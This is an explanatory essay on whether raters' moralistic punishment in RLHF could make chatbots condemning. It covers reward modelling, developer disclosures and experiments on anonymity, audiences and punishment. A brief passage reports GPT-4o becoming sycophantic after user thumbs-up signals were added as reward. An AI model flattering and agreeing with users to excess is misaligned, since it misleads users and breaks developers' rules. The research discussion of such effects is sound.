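# Whether moralistic punishment by human raters distorts the values AI systems learn

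## How ratings shape a model, and what counts as excessive punishment

Companies train AI chatbots partly on the judgements of raters, who compare or score a model's answers and whose identities are rarely public. Many of those answers concern wrongdoing, because users confess to things, complain about other people and ask what an offender deserves. Psychologists and economists have long studied how people punish moral wrongs, and whether they punish differently when nobody is watching. If raters favour harsher answers than they or others would endorse, a model trained on their choices could become just as harsh.

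Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they stole a twelve-dollar phone charger from a shop and have felt bad about it since. The model drafts two replies. In the measured reply, it agrees that the theft was wrong, suggests going back to pay, and warns that the shop could still report it. In the condemning reply, it calls the user a thief who deserves nobody's trust and urges them to go to the police and ask for the heaviest sentence the law allows. A rater prefers the condemning reply.

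### From a rating to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the dominant method of turning such preferences into behaviour, according to Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). It starts with a language model that can only continue text. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes that model as a "document generator" that reflects the biases of its source material. It might respond to the confession with a sermon or with tips on avoiding store cameras.

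People then write example answers to various prompts, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. Early training procedures relied heavily on this stage, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The people who write example answers to confessions set a tone for the model's replies before raters compare any answers.

Raters then compare two or more answers to one prompt and mark which they prefer, often on a graded scale. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale, from Anthropic's early work, that forces a choice. Developers commonly discard the grades and keep only which answer won, so the data doesn't distinguish a rater who found the condemning reply slightly clearer from one who felt outrage at the thief. Where several raters judged the same pair, the developer combines their votes, for instance by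 majority. The developer then uses the results to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate any answer. This training usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that people prefer one over the other.

In the last step, the chatbot produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person reads most of these answers. Raters' reactions to a limited set of confessions can therefore determine how the chatbot replies to confessions no rater saw. Some developers skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly, as in direct preference optimization (DPO). Coyne argues that almost all the same questions about raters arise with this method.

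Lambert points out that the winning answer in a comparison is often only better than the alternatives shown. When both replies to the thief are harsh, the rater can choose the less harsh one but cannot record in the comparison that both went too far.

Ratings can give a model traits that nobody intended. Lambert warns that raters' biases, such as choosing an answer for its opening words, pass easily into the final model. In a public example from April 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward signal for GPT-4o. OpenAI said the change made the model more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users to excess. *SpecEval* (2025) treats the episode as a breach of OpenAI's written rules for its models. The episode supports the idea that ratings can instil unintended traits, but it is little evidence that they make models punitive, because GPT-4o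 became too indulgent.

### How much human rating remains in 2026

Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that many teams new to RLHF leave out human data because it is slow and expensive to collect. Still, two of the three best-known developers confirm that they use human preference data. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it engages crowd workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Google lists "human-preference data" among the post-training material for its Gemini 3 Pro family in its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) and in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*.

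It is harder to tell whether OpenAI still uses human ratings. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that reinforcement learning teaches its models to reason, and that this reasoning helps them follow the company's written policies. The card's account of training doesn't mention human raters. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists data from vendors and experienced professionals, synthetic data from earlier GPT models, and users' interactions with ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. It doesn't mention preference ratings either. European law requires these summaries, and the form asks about training content in broad categories, so the omission is weak evidence that OpenAI has stopped using ratings. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin collected 80 such summaries for *GPAI Training Transparency* and found the information vague and incomplete.

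Developers now use written principles for much of the work that human raters once did. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) explains that in Constitutional AI, a language model generates example answers and preference data from a list of principles that people wrote. Other developers give an AI judge a rubric of scoring criteria. Anthropic states in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that the document plays "a crucial role in our training process" and is the final authority on the character the company intends for its model. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which the company calls its "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Anthropic also found that training on a small set of chats in which the model advises a user on an ethical dilemma was enough to eliminate one kind of misconduct in its tests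 of autonomous agents.

Researchers who describe the field as a whole still give human feedback a large role. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) acknowledges the shift towards synthetic data generated from specifications and constitutions, but maintains that human feedback "continues to play a central role". *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* goes further, stating that most providers rely heavily on RLHF and disclose little about how they use it.

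People also influence AI feedback. Developers train some AI judges on human judgements, so a rater's harshness can indirectly affect the models those judges help train. Coyne adds that a model applying a written principle relies on its pre-training text for the meaning of the words, and people wrote nearly all of that text. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) observes that developers also use human judgements in safety classifiers and benchmarks. A punitive rater could therefore affect how a developer tests a model as well as how it trains one.

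### Who punishes whom

Moralistic punishment means penalizing someone for what the punisher believes is a moral wrong. Punishment by the victim is called second-party, and punishment by an observer who was not harmed is called third-party. A shopkeeper who bans the charger thief punishes as a second party. The rater has lost nothing, so any punishment by the rater in this case is third-party. The roles can change during adversarial testing, in which workers try to provoke a model into bad conduct. A worker insulted by the model may feel like the victim and score it accordingly.

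A rater can punish the model's answer with a low score, punish the user by favouring answers that blame or lecture them, or punish someone the user describes. If a user says a flatmate has been taking money from a shared jar, for example, the rater can punish the flatmate by favouring an answer that recommends eviction or a call to the police. The harm comes later, to users who receive condemning answers and to people those users punish on a chatbot's advice. The rating need not hurt anyone in the original conversation, which is often a test prompt about invented people.

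These targets need separate evidence because raters' incentives differ between them. Users who rate answers in their own chats have little reason to reward a reply that condemns them, but they may be very pleased by one that condemns the flatmate. Training on these ratings could make a model gentler towards users and harsher towards absent people. Paid raters read other people's confessions, so they don't have the same reason to spare the user.

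A low score becomes moralistic punishment when the rater sets it below what the answer's quality warrants because the model, or its maker, seems to deserve it. A rater who marks down an answer for misstating the law on shoplifting is doing quality control. The rater who chose the condemning reply to the thief may also have had no wish to punish. That reply may have been better written, or the rater may have read the measured reply as condoning theft.

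Counting refusals would be a poor way to measure punitiveness. A condemning response blames, lectures or recommends a penalty, whereas a refusal only declines to do what the user asked. A rater who prefers refusals may simply be cautious about harm, and a model can refuse without condemning anyone.

### Anonymous to whom

Experiments on punishment often compare people who punish in private with people who punish in front of an audience. A rater has several possible audiences, and may be visible to some but hidden from others.

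Raters are almost completely anonymous to the public. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stress that users cannot know who a model's raters are or what biases they hold. Raters are just as anonymous to the people they judge. The person who confessed to the theft will never learn who preferred to see them condemned, and cannot answer back or retaliate.

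Many raters work alone at a screen, but some share a chat room with other raters. Coyne quotes OpenAI's researchers as saying that they answered raters' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room for their 2022 model, InstructGPT. Anthropic kept a similar channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Raters who join these discussions have colleagues who may recognise their views.

Employers usually see more of what raters do than anyone else. OpenAI measured how often prospective InstructGPT raters agreed with its researchers and screened out most of those who fell below 75 per cent. Anthropic did not select on agreement in its work of the same year, but it banned a few workers for very poor data, which required tracing ratings to the people who gave them. Paid raters are thus usually anonymous to the public but tracked by the company or vendor that pays them. Tracking could restrain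 a harsh rater, or it could encourage one who believes that the employer wants severity. Experiments are needed to determine which happens, and whether people punish more or less when unobserved.

### Four standards of excess

Harshness is excessive only by reference to some standard, and four are worth keeping apart.

The most personal test is whether the rater would endorse the rating on reflection. Raters work quickly, and a confession can provoke a flash of anger. If the rater, asked a week later to give reasons, would withdraw the preference for the condemning reply, the original rating was harsher than the rater endorses. A rating that the rater still stands by passes this test, however severe the reply.

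Another way to judge whether punishment is excessive is to compare it with the views of the people the model serves. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* puts the question "whose human feedback?" first among the problems of RLHF. Raters are seldom representative of users. Lodoen and Orchard repeat older figures in which Filipino and Bangladeshi nationals made up half of OpenAI's raters, while Anthropic's were largely white. These figures don't show who is harsher, but they do mean that a preference common among raters may be rare among users.

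The proportion standard measures a penalty against the wrong itself rather than against opinion. A penalty for a twelve-dollar theft could be excessive because it doesn't fit the theft or because it exceeds what would deter it, and these two tests can give different results. If shops catch one thief in twenty, a fine has to exceed 240 dollars before stealing a twelve-dollar charger loses money on average, and many people would call that fine out of proportion to the charger. Anyone who applies this standard has to say which test they mean. The heaviest sentence the law allows would fail both tests in most places.

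The last standard is developers' instructions, which in 2026 lean against condemnation. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counts "unnecessarily judgmental caveats" as a fault and reports that the model is less prone to them. The forum post *Claude's Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too* adapts Anthropic's document and keeps its list of things to avoid, including moralizing when nobody has asked for ethical guidance and needlessly assuming bad intent. Under rules like these, the reply that condemns the thief is clearly a mistake.

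A rating can be excessive by one standard and acceptable by another. A retired shopkeeper might prefer a reply that condemns a petty thief, and still defend that choice on reflection. The rating is then not excessive by the shopkeeper's own standard. It is excessive by the population's standard if most users would rather see the thief pay and move on, and it also breaks the developer's instructions. If the model were used in a town where most people want petty thieves prosecuted to the full extent of the law, the rating would no longer be excessive by the population's standard, but it would still break the developer's instructions. Conversely, a gentle rater whose instructions favour stern warnings about crime may follow them, pick a stern answer and regret it. That rating is excessive by the rater's own standard but correct under the employer's instructions.

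The standard that should apply depends on the raters' role. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the developer's own judgement to new cases, give independent evidence about some fact or about what the community believes, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. A developer that uses raters to extend its own judgement has strong reason to overrule the shopkeeper. A developer that treats them as a small legislature has much less reason to do so, provided that it chose them at random or as a representative sample. Coyne finds that developers often leave the role unstated. OpenAI told its InstructGPT raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which a rater could take to mean by the standards of company policy, the community or personal conviction. Ratings gathered under such an instruction mix these standards, and nobody can tell from the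 choices alone which one a rater used.

### The hypothesis as a chain

The worry about punitive raters combines five claims, each of which could be true while the next is false:

1. Anonymity releases punitiveness: people punish or condemn more when others cannot identify them.
2. Rating an AI engages that tendency, even though the task is to judge text and the wrongdoer is often fictional.
3. Raters share the tendency, so that it pushes most of them the same way.
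4. The reward model learns it as a general preference for condemning answers, and not as a quirk of a few prompts.
5. The trained model shows it in conversations with users, after all the other training it receives.

No known study follows the whole process from an anonymous rater to a punitive model, so the evidence for each step has to come from different kinds of research. The claim that raters share the tendency is especially important because averaging does not remove a shared bias, whereas if some raters are severe and others lenient, their errors partly cancel once a developer combines enough ratings. Developers have published little that would help distinguish these cases. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* cites a review of major RLHF papers in which most methods sections gave no statistics on agreement between raters. Such statistics would not settle the matter,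 since raters who share a bias also agree with one another.

The argument also depends on some links more than others. Even if anonymity makes people milder, raters might still be too harsh for some other reason, such as haste or the wording of their instructions, and a reward model would learn that harshness just as readily. If the reward model didn't learn this harshness, the ratings couldn't pass it on to the chatbot by this route. The chatbot might still condemn its users, because it could have picked up the habit from pre-training text, the example answers or an AI judge's reading of a written principle. A harsh chatbot is therefore weak evidence about raters until someone compares it with the same model before it learned from their preferences.

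## Laboratory experiments on punishment with and without an audience

To test whether anonymity makes people more punitive, researchers stage a small wrong, give a bystander the chance to punish it, and vary who will learn what the bystander did. Most results show bystanders punishing less in private. Some still punish in private, though, and in a few experiments people punished less when they had an audience.

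### The third-party punishment game

The economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher set the pattern for this research in 2004. In their game, player A receives 100 points, worth real money, and may give up to half of them to player B, who has none. Player C starts with 50 points and can spend them to punish A, who loses three points for each one C spends. If A keeps everything and C spends 14 points, A finishes with 58, B with nothing and C with 36. C gets nothing in return, so a purely selfish C would never punish.

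About 60 per cent of the 22 observers paid to punish A for giving away less than half. When A gave nothing, they spent 14 points on average, as in the example. They spent less as the gift grew, and almost nothing when A shared equally. The punishment was too light to make selfishness unprofitable, because A still finished eight points better off by giving nothing than by sharing equally.

Fehr and Fischbacher also let observers punish in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by acting selfishly but both do better if both cooperate. *Audience effects on moralistic punishment* (Kurzban, DeScioli and O'Brien, 2007) reports that 11 of the 24 observers punished a player who had exploited a cooperative partner. Other early experiments found less punishment. In one that the paper cites, only 15 per cent of participants paid to punish an unfair player, a share not significantly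 different from the share who punished a fair one.

*Anonymity versus Privacy in the Dictator Game* (Winking, 2014) distinguishes anonymity, in which others see an action without knowing who did it, from privacy, in which they don't see the action at all. In Fehr and Fischbacher's experiment, the players never learned one another's identities, but they saw Player C's deduction. The experiment might therefore suggest that people punish readily when they are anonymous, but it didn't test whether they do so in private. A paid AI rater is less anonymous than Player C, because the employer can usually trace each rating.

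### More punishment in front of an audience

Kurzban and his co-authors studied punishment when not even the experimenter could tell who had punished. They first had students at the University of Pennsylvania play a trust game. One student could split $20 evenly and end the game, or trust a second student, who could then share $40 evenly or keep most of it. The researchers picked a case in which the second student had kept $39 and left the first with $1, and showed it to new participants. Each new participant had $7 and could spend any of it to reduce the second student's payoff, by $3 for every dollar spent.

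In the anonymous condition, observers divided their money between two envelopes and dropped the one holding the deduction into an opaque bin on their way out. In the other condition, observers met an experimenter outside the room and counted the deduction together. Nine of the 24 anonymous observers punished (38 per cent), against nine of the 19 who met the experimenter (47 per cent). The main test fell just short of statistical significance, so the researchers added an analysis comparing how many people in each condition had spent more than half of their money. Only this added analysis showed a clear difference. With 43 observers, the experiment is weak evidence that an audience increases punishment.

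Their other experiment was larger and involved a less excusable wrong. In a prisoner's dilemma with the moves labelled "Cooperate" and "Defect", one student cooperated and the other defected, taking $30 and leaving the cooperator with nothing. If both had cooperated, each would have received $25. New participants received $10 and could again take three dollars from the defector for each dollar they spent. The researchers added a condition in which each participant would have to stand up and tell a room of about 15 people how much they had spent.

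| Who would know the decision | Observers | Share who punished | Average spent, out of $10 | Average loss to the defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 31 | 42% | $1.06 | $3.18 |
| The experimenter | 26 | 65% | $2.54 | $7.62 |
| The experimenter and other participants | 30 | 67% | $3.17 | $9.51 |

Both audiences, including the single onlooker, raised spending on punishment significantly above the private level, and they did not differ significantly from each other. Punishment could deter defection only when there was an audience, because defecting had gained the defector $5, which was more than the average private deduction but much less than the deductions people made in front of others.

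The observed participants may have guessed what the experimenters hoped to find, but Kurzban and colleagues reply that each participant saw only one condition and would have had to guess both the comparison and the predicted direction. They accept that participants may have worried about not looking punitive enough, but they had designed the experiment to create that worry. No participant wrote that they had punished because someone was watching, though at least one tried to deceive the others in the room by announcing a false outcome.

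In Kurzban's experiments, participants who lost their privacy also lost their anonymity, so the results cannot show whether it mattered that others knew the decision or that they knew who made it. Piazza and Bering (2008) designed a short study to separate the two, *The effects of perceived anonymity on altruistic punishment*. Participants could give up their own money to punish someone who had behaved selfishly in an economic game. A third of them decided in complete privacy, a third were told that another player would see their decision but not their name, and the rest were told that this player would see both. Participants punished least when the decision was completely private.

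These results concern bystanders, but victims seem to care less about being watched. Kurzban and colleagues compare their findings with a 1995 experiment by Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick, in which players could reject an unfair split at their own expense. Players rejected unfair splits about as often when the experimenter could not learn their choices. If this difference is real, anonymity should have little effect on how harshly a worker punishes a chatbot that has just insulted them during adversarial testing, and more effect on a rater who reads about a wrong done to somebody else.

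### Do private witnesses punish at all?

Even the modest punishment that observers inflict in private may result partly from the design of the game. *Do humans really punish altruistically?* (Pedersen, Kurzban and McCullough, 2013) lists five features of the standard version that could inflate it. Player C can do nothing except punish, so every mistake counts as punishment. The victim sees what C does. C usually states in advance how much to deduct for each possible gift, which suggests that the answers should vary. C is also predicting a reaction to wrongs that have not yet happened, and people predict their own reactions poorly. Finally, researchers who ask only about anger can mistake envy for it, because people who report one tend to report the other.

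Pedersen and colleagues removed or reduced all five in an experiment with 315 students at the University of Miami. Each student sat alone at a computer and believed that two other people were playing. A scripted player took either $4 or nothing from the student or from a stranger. In the next round the student received $5 and could give the scripted player money, do nothing, or remove some of that player's money by paying a quarter of the amount removed. No third player would see the result.

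Only 2 of the 65 students who watched someone take $4 from a stranger deducted at least that much from the taker's money, compared with 13 of the 61 who lost the $4 themselves. Witnesses judged the act about as wrong as victims did, but reported hardly more anger than students who had watched a fair round. They did feel envy, but it was weaker in a separate group that started the game with $9, the same amount the taker ended up with.

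Eleven of the 65 witnesses paid to take something from the unfair player even in private, and a larger sample might have shown a small average effect. The researchers also changed several features at once, so they cannot tell which one had inflated earlier results. In 2018, Pedersen and McCullough, with William McAuliffe, reported a similar pattern from five experiments that used insults instead of stolen money. People insulted by a stranger punished the insulter, but people who saw a stranger being insulted generally did not.

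Two surveys in the 2013 work, in which people only imagined the game, come closest to AI rating. Among online workers who imagined watching the unfair round, 16 per cent said they would remove at least $4, compared with 3 per cent of the real witnesses. The figure for a student sample was 6 per cent, so the online workers exaggerated much more. But both groups predicted far more anger than real witnesses reported, with averages of about 1.5 and 0.5 respectively on a scale from zero to five.

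Pedersen and colleagues treat imagined reactions as a source of error because they study how people behave when a wrong really happens. Raters, however, regularly work with imagined wrongs. If imagining a wrong provokes more anger than witnessing one, raters could be harsher in their ratings than they would be when responding to a real wrong. The surveys are only weak evidence of this because they asked about deductions in a money game.

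### Habits carried over from public life

Some people pay to punish a selfish stranger in anonymous experiments, where their reputation is not at stake. Jordan and Rand (2019), in *Signaling when no one is watching*, still trace this behaviour to reputation. Punishing a selfish person can show others that the punisher is trustworthy. In ordinary life, somebody usually is watching or may hear about it later, and checking each time takes effort and can look calculating. People therefore assume by default that their reputation is at stake, and some keep doing so in an anonymous experiment.

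Jordan and Rand use the theory to make a prediction that would not follow from a simple dislike of selfishness. Punishing is a weaker signal of trustworthiness than helping, so it adds little to the reputation of someone who has just had the chance to share money and has already shown what they are like, whether they shared or not. Someone who has not had that chance gains more from punishing. If habits formed in public govern private behaviour, people should punish more when they have had no chance to share, even though nobody will know.

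Across seven anonymous online experiments with 8,440 participants, people reported more outrage at a selfish act when they could not share. Four more experiments, with 6,076 participants, measured punishment that cost money and found the same pattern. In some of the outrage experiments, participants also rated how much punishing would improve a person's reputation, or how much they cared about their own. Consistent with the theory, the chance to share appeared to lower outrage partly by lowering these concerns. However, this support is statistical, and the researchers had included one of the two measures for a different purpose.

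A rival explanation is that people who refuse to share punish less because they sympathize with another selfish person or don't want to be hypocrites. The chance to share would then reduce punishment only among people who refuse. Jordan and Rand estimated how likely each participant was to share and found some evidence that the effect was not limited to people likely to refuse.

They also compared people who tend to deliberate with people who rely on quick judgement. In the anonymous punishment experiments, the less deliberative participants reacted more strongly to the chance to share. This difference did not appear in the experiments where reputation was at stake (3,422 participants), presumably because deliberative people also had reason to consider their reputation there. It was also absent from the outrage experiments. Condemning was free in those, so deliberative people could not save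 money by noticing that nobody was watching, as they could in the anonymous punishment experiments.

Jordan and Rand's account is consistent with the finding that audiences increase punishment, and it explains why some punishment remains without an audience. They argue that people who punish anonymously are following a habit formed in public, which anonymity weakens, rather than a separate private desire to punish. A rater who works quickly and alone might still condemn a wrongdoer much as they would in front of others. The rating task also gives raters no chance to share anything with anyone, and people without such a chance reported more outrage in these experiments.

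Competition, as well as reputation, could explain why people punish. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, argue that people often punish in order to compete, since most games let the punisher destroy more than they spend and so improve their position relative to the target. Fehr and Fischbacher's game allows for this motive. Player C has 50 points, so A is richer than C after every unequal split and level with C after an equal one, when punishment almost stops. The envy in Pedersen's experiment fits the same explanation. A rater isn't competing with an invented shoplifter, so any punishment that comes from rivalry should disappear from the rating task.

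### When an audience holds people back

People don't always admire punishers. *Why we don't always punish* (2019) reports that victims who choose not to punish seem trustworthy and altruistic, and that people think better of punishment by a third party than of the same punishment by a victim. In *Third-Party Punishment or Compensation?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2021) asked 103 students in Shanghai to rate third parties who had responded to an unfair split. On a seven-point scale, third parties who spent half their money on punishment scored 5.4 for trustworthiness and 2.1 for niceness. Those who could have punished but kept their money scored 2.0 for trustworthiness and 5.0 for niceness. Someone who wants to seem nice therefore has a reason to punish less when watched.

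Li and colleagues had participants respond to an unfair split, either in secret or in the open. When participants could choose freely between punishing the offender and compensating the victim, they preferred punishment in secret and compensation in the open. The researchers had expected no preference in secret, so the result needs to be replicated. Still, it comes closer than any other laboratory finding to supporting the idea that anonymity makes people more punitive. The result also depended on having both options, because participants who could only punish or do nothing, or only compensate or do nothing, showed no such preference in either setting.

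Li and colleagues describe two earlier experiments. In one, Bettina Rockenbach and Manfred Milinski found that some punishers will spend money to hide that they punished. In the other, Yutaka Horita and Masanori Takezawa found that an audience increased punishment only among people who were not hot-tempered. Li and colleagues attribute this to hot-tempered people punishing less in front of others to hide their anger. If they are right, an average across all participants can hide opposite reactions, and privacy could make hot-tempered raters harsher and the rest milder.

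An audience might also make people more careful about whom they punish, or much less careful. *How reputation does (and does not) drive people to punish without looking* describes the pessimistic view, held by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and others, that people who want to seem as appalled as everyone around them punish hastily and out of proportion. *Punitive but discerning* reports a test that used cases whose merits were unclear. Democrats read about a biologist facing allegations, and Republicans read about a dean whom critics accused of discriminating against men. Participants could give 30 cents to a campaign to hold the accused accountable. In the public condition, another player would learn of this choice before deciding how much of a dollar to share with the participant.

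Concern for reputation increased punishment even when it was unclear whether the punishment was deserved, but people still considered the merits of the case. In companion studies, participants expected a punisher to gain more credit when the offence was clear than when it was ambiguous. Some who thought a punishment questionable still expected others to approve of it. An audience can therefore lead people to impose punishments they do not endorse, which are excessive by the standard of the punisher's own judgment, described earlier. A rater would be at risk of this when observed by someone who seems to want severity.

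### From the laboratory to the rating screen

The experiments weaken the simple claim that anonymity makes people more punitive. Bystanders whose only option was to punish generally punished less in private, and the exceptions depended on temper or on whether a kinder option was available. Whether raters behave the same way depends on how closely their task resembles these games.

The company that pays a rater is an audience much like the experimenter outside the room in Kurzban's experiment, who was the only audience but still more than doubled spending on punishment. But the experimenter had given no instructions about how harsh to be, so participants relied on their own sense of what would look good. A rater usually has instructions and may lose work for ignoring them. If the instructions warn against moralizing, concern for reputation should make a traceable rater more lenient, though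 it made Kurzban's participants harsher.

The rating task also brings back some features that Pedersen and colleagues removed. Raters respond to descriptions of wrongs, one after another, and often have to choose between the answers provided. If both answers condemn the thief, even a careless click records a preference for a condemning answer. Harshness produced by this limited choice might disappear if the same rater could write the answer.

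The biggest difference between these games and AI rating is money. Almost everyone in these experiments had to pay to punish, so a person who punished less in private may have felt just as punitive but preferred to keep the money. One of Kurzban's anonymous participants wrote that there was "no reason not to take as much money as I could". Independent judges who read the participants' explanations also found the anonymous participants more selfish than those who had to announce their decisions. Anonymity may therefore have reduced punishment by freeing participants to act on greed.

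A rater gives up nothing by preferring the reply that condemns the charger thief. Because raters have no money to save by holding back, privacy might make no difference to them, or it might free them to condemn in ways they would be embarrassed to defend. Costly punishment also excludes people who feel some indignation but not enough to spend a dollar on it, and all of them can act on that indignation in a rating task. The amounts that observers spent in the laboratory are therefore weak evidence of how harsh anonymous raters will be.

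## Studies of condemnation that costs nothing

Raters pay nothing to condemn, so studies of free condemnation resemble their task more than games in which people spend their own money to punish. People seem to punish somewhat more harshly when it is free. The evidence that anonymity makes them even harsher is mixed, and depends on what the anonymous people are compared with.

### Putting a price on punishment

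In *Strengths of social ties modulate brain computations for third-party punishment*, Tang, Qu and colleagues (2023) compared free and costly punishment directly. They gave 31 Chinese students the observer's role in a game much like Fehr and Fischbacher's. Another player kept 80, 85 or 90 of 100 yuan and left the rest to a stranger. The student started each round with 50 yuan and had five seconds to choose a number from 0 to 30, in steps of five. The unfair player lost three times that number. In half the blocks of rounds the student also gave up the chosen amount, and in the other half punishing was free.

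The students chose 6.15 on average when punishment had a price and 8.32 when it was free, an increase of about a third. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.021), but a sample of 31 leaves its true size uncertain. Even when punishment was free, the students chose far less than the maximum. At the average of 8.32, a player who had kept 85 yuan would lose about 25 and still finish with four times as much as the stranger.

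Some of this restraint probably came from the choice of targets. The students imagined the unfair player as a particular person, from a close relative to a complete stranger, and punished more as the relationship grew more distant. Raters judge strangers, so an average that includes friends and family may understate how harsh they would be. The cost of punishing may also have been imaginary. Tang and colleagues mention only a flat payment of 100 yuan for taking part, and if the students knew that their spending would not reduce their pay, they had less reason to hold back in the costly rounds.

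The result fits the suggestion that people in private money games punish less partly because they want to keep the money. It doesn't show how privacy affects punishment that costs no money, because Tang and colleagues did not vary who would learn of the students' choices. Jordan and Rand's measures of outrage that cost nothing to express don't show this either, because all of those participants were anonymous.

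### Anger that carries over

A passing mood can affect a judgement more when condemning someone has no consequences for the person judging. In *Sober Second Thought* (Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock, 1998), participants watched either a video that made them angry or an emotionally neutral one. In what looked like a separate study, they then read fictional cases in which one person had harmed another, and decided how responsible the offender was and how much punishment they deserved. Some participants were accountable for their judgements and others were anonymous.

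Participants who had seen the upsetting video used fewer details of each case, and their anger carried over more strongly into blame and punishment. Holding them accountable made their reasoning more complex and weakened this effect. The pattern held in four cases that differed in the kind of harm and how far the defendant intended it.

This is better evidence for the worry about anonymous raters than anything in the money games, but it supports a narrower claim than "anonymity makes people punitive". Anonymous participants were more likely to take their anger at one person out on another.

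The same researchers then found a limit to the effect in *Rage and reason* (Goldberg, Lerner and Tetlock, 1999). They showed three groups of students a film scene of a man beating up a helpless teenager. They told one group that the man had been punished, another that he had escaped punishment on a technicality, and the third nothing about his fate. A fourth group saw no film. All 133 students then judged the four cases from the earlier experiment.

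The three groups that saw the film were about equally angry, but anger predicted harshness only among students who believed that the man had escaped. Differences in anger accounted for about half of the variation in how punitive those students were, though this figure is imprecise because the group had only 29 members. In the other groups, anger accounted for 3 per cent or less. Students who believed that the man had escaped also used simpler and more punitive rules of thumb to decide who was responsible. An irritable temperament probably does not explain the result, because irritable people should have been harsher in every group.

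Raters often work through a queue of unrelated conversations, and many of the wrongs described in them go unpunished. A rater who has just read about an unreported assault might be harsher on someone who shoplifted a phone charger in the next conversation. A developer could test for this by shuffling the queue and comparing ratings of the same answer after different conversations.

A long queue of messages could also skew a rater's judgement. *Morality in the anthropocene* (Robertson, Shariff and Van Bavel, 2024), a review of research on moral behaviour online, reports that a wrong seems less unethical to people after they have read about it repeatedly, and that people who watch for something very common tend to see it even when it isn't there. Raters might therefore become more tolerant of familiar offences but too quick to find fault in innocent messages.

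### Being seen and having to explain

In Kurzban's experiments, people with an audience punished more than those in private. An audience that only sees a decision gives people a reason to look good. Lerner's accountable participants also had to justify their decisions, so they had a reason to check whether their arguments would survive questioning. A paid rater can easily be observed without having to justify anything, because the employer can trace every click to an account but may never ask for an explanation.

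In practice the two are hard to separate, as a set of experiments on self-assessment shows. In *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement*, Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues (2002) had 77 students write a short essay and grade it themselves. Some wrote their first names on their papers and expected to defend their grades in a ten-minute conversation with an expert. The others used a number they chose and believed that nobody could trace the grades to them. The accountable students gave themselves slightly lower grades, 6.31 against 6.82 on a nine-point scale. After a later experiment in the series, the researchers attributed the effect to being identifiable.

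Visibility alone can therefore make people more critical of their own work, but this doesn't show that it makes them fairer to others. The students graded themselves lower because they expected to be evaluated and began to think about their weaknesses. A rater who marks down somebody else's answer doesn't expose any such weakness of their own.

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, predicted that people who know their audience's views, and have not yet committed themselves, will take the easy course of adopting them. If they don't know the audience's views, they are more likely to criticize their own reasoning in advance. Once people have committed themselves, accountability can lead them to spend their effort defending what they have already said. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that having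 to answer to Congress and the courts should in principle make a government's thinking more complex, but that too many audiences can lead to "analysis paralysis".

Most paid raters know something of their audience's views, because their instructions reveal at least some of what the employer wants. A rater who must justify choosing the condemning reply may look for a sentence in the guidelines that supports it. If raters are asked for reasons after they choose, they could simply find a better defence for a hasty choice.

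### When employees rate their managers

Many companies ask employees to rate their managers, a practice known as upward appraisal. In an early study of how anonymity affects these ratings, *The Effects of Feedback Accountability on Upward Appraisal Ratings* (1994), David Antonioni found that anonymous employees rated managers less favourably than named employees did. Managers preferred the process when raters gave their names, while employees preferred it to be anonymous.

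This pattern fits the worry about anonymous raters, but it could equally come from named employees being too generous. Morgeson, Mumford and Campion (2005), in *Coming Full Circle*, a review of such programmes, favour the second explanation for Antonioni's result, because employees who gave their names feared the repercussions of giving a low rating. They conclude that anonymity makes accurate ratings more likely, at least when the purpose is to help managers improve.

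Fear of a powerful manager inflates ratings, but people also seem to soften a judgement merely because they expect to deliver it to the person concerned. In *Effects of Feedback Accountability and Self-Rating Information on Employee Appraisals* (2007), business students played supervisors and rated a fictitious subordinate. When the subordinate's work was poor, students who expected to deliver feedback gave more lenient ratings than those who did not, even though a supervisor has little to fear from a subordinate.

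Named and anonymous scores can also be nearly the same. Smith and Hotchkiss (2014), in *Evaluating the Effects of Non-Anonymity on Student Team-Member Evaluations*, analysed data from 239 students who rated their teammates three times during a term, on a scale from one to seven. Some classes attached the raters' names and others did not. The average scores never differed by more than a tenth of a point, and named students were slightly more generous in the first round but slightly harsher in the second. Both groups reported spending about the same time and thought on the ratings, but named students said they had been less candid when giving negative feedback.

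This study is a weak test of harshness, because the average scores were all above 6.4 and the students had been taught to criticize supportively. It does suggest that people can withhold criticism without changing their scores much, which a comparison of scores alone would not show.

To tell honesty from harshness, researchers need to know how good the work was. Two experiments measured accuracy by having people rate performances on video. In *Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability of Performance Ratings*, Mero and Motowidlo (1995) found that 247 students rated more accurately when they had to justify their ratings in writing. In *Subordinate Ratings of Supervisor Performance*, Doyle asked 150 people to rate four trainers under one of three conditions: anonymity, accountability for accuracy, or accountability that encouraged them to appease the person they rated.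 Those accountable for accuracy did better than the anonymous raters on one of four measures, how well they told stronger performers from weaker ones overall.

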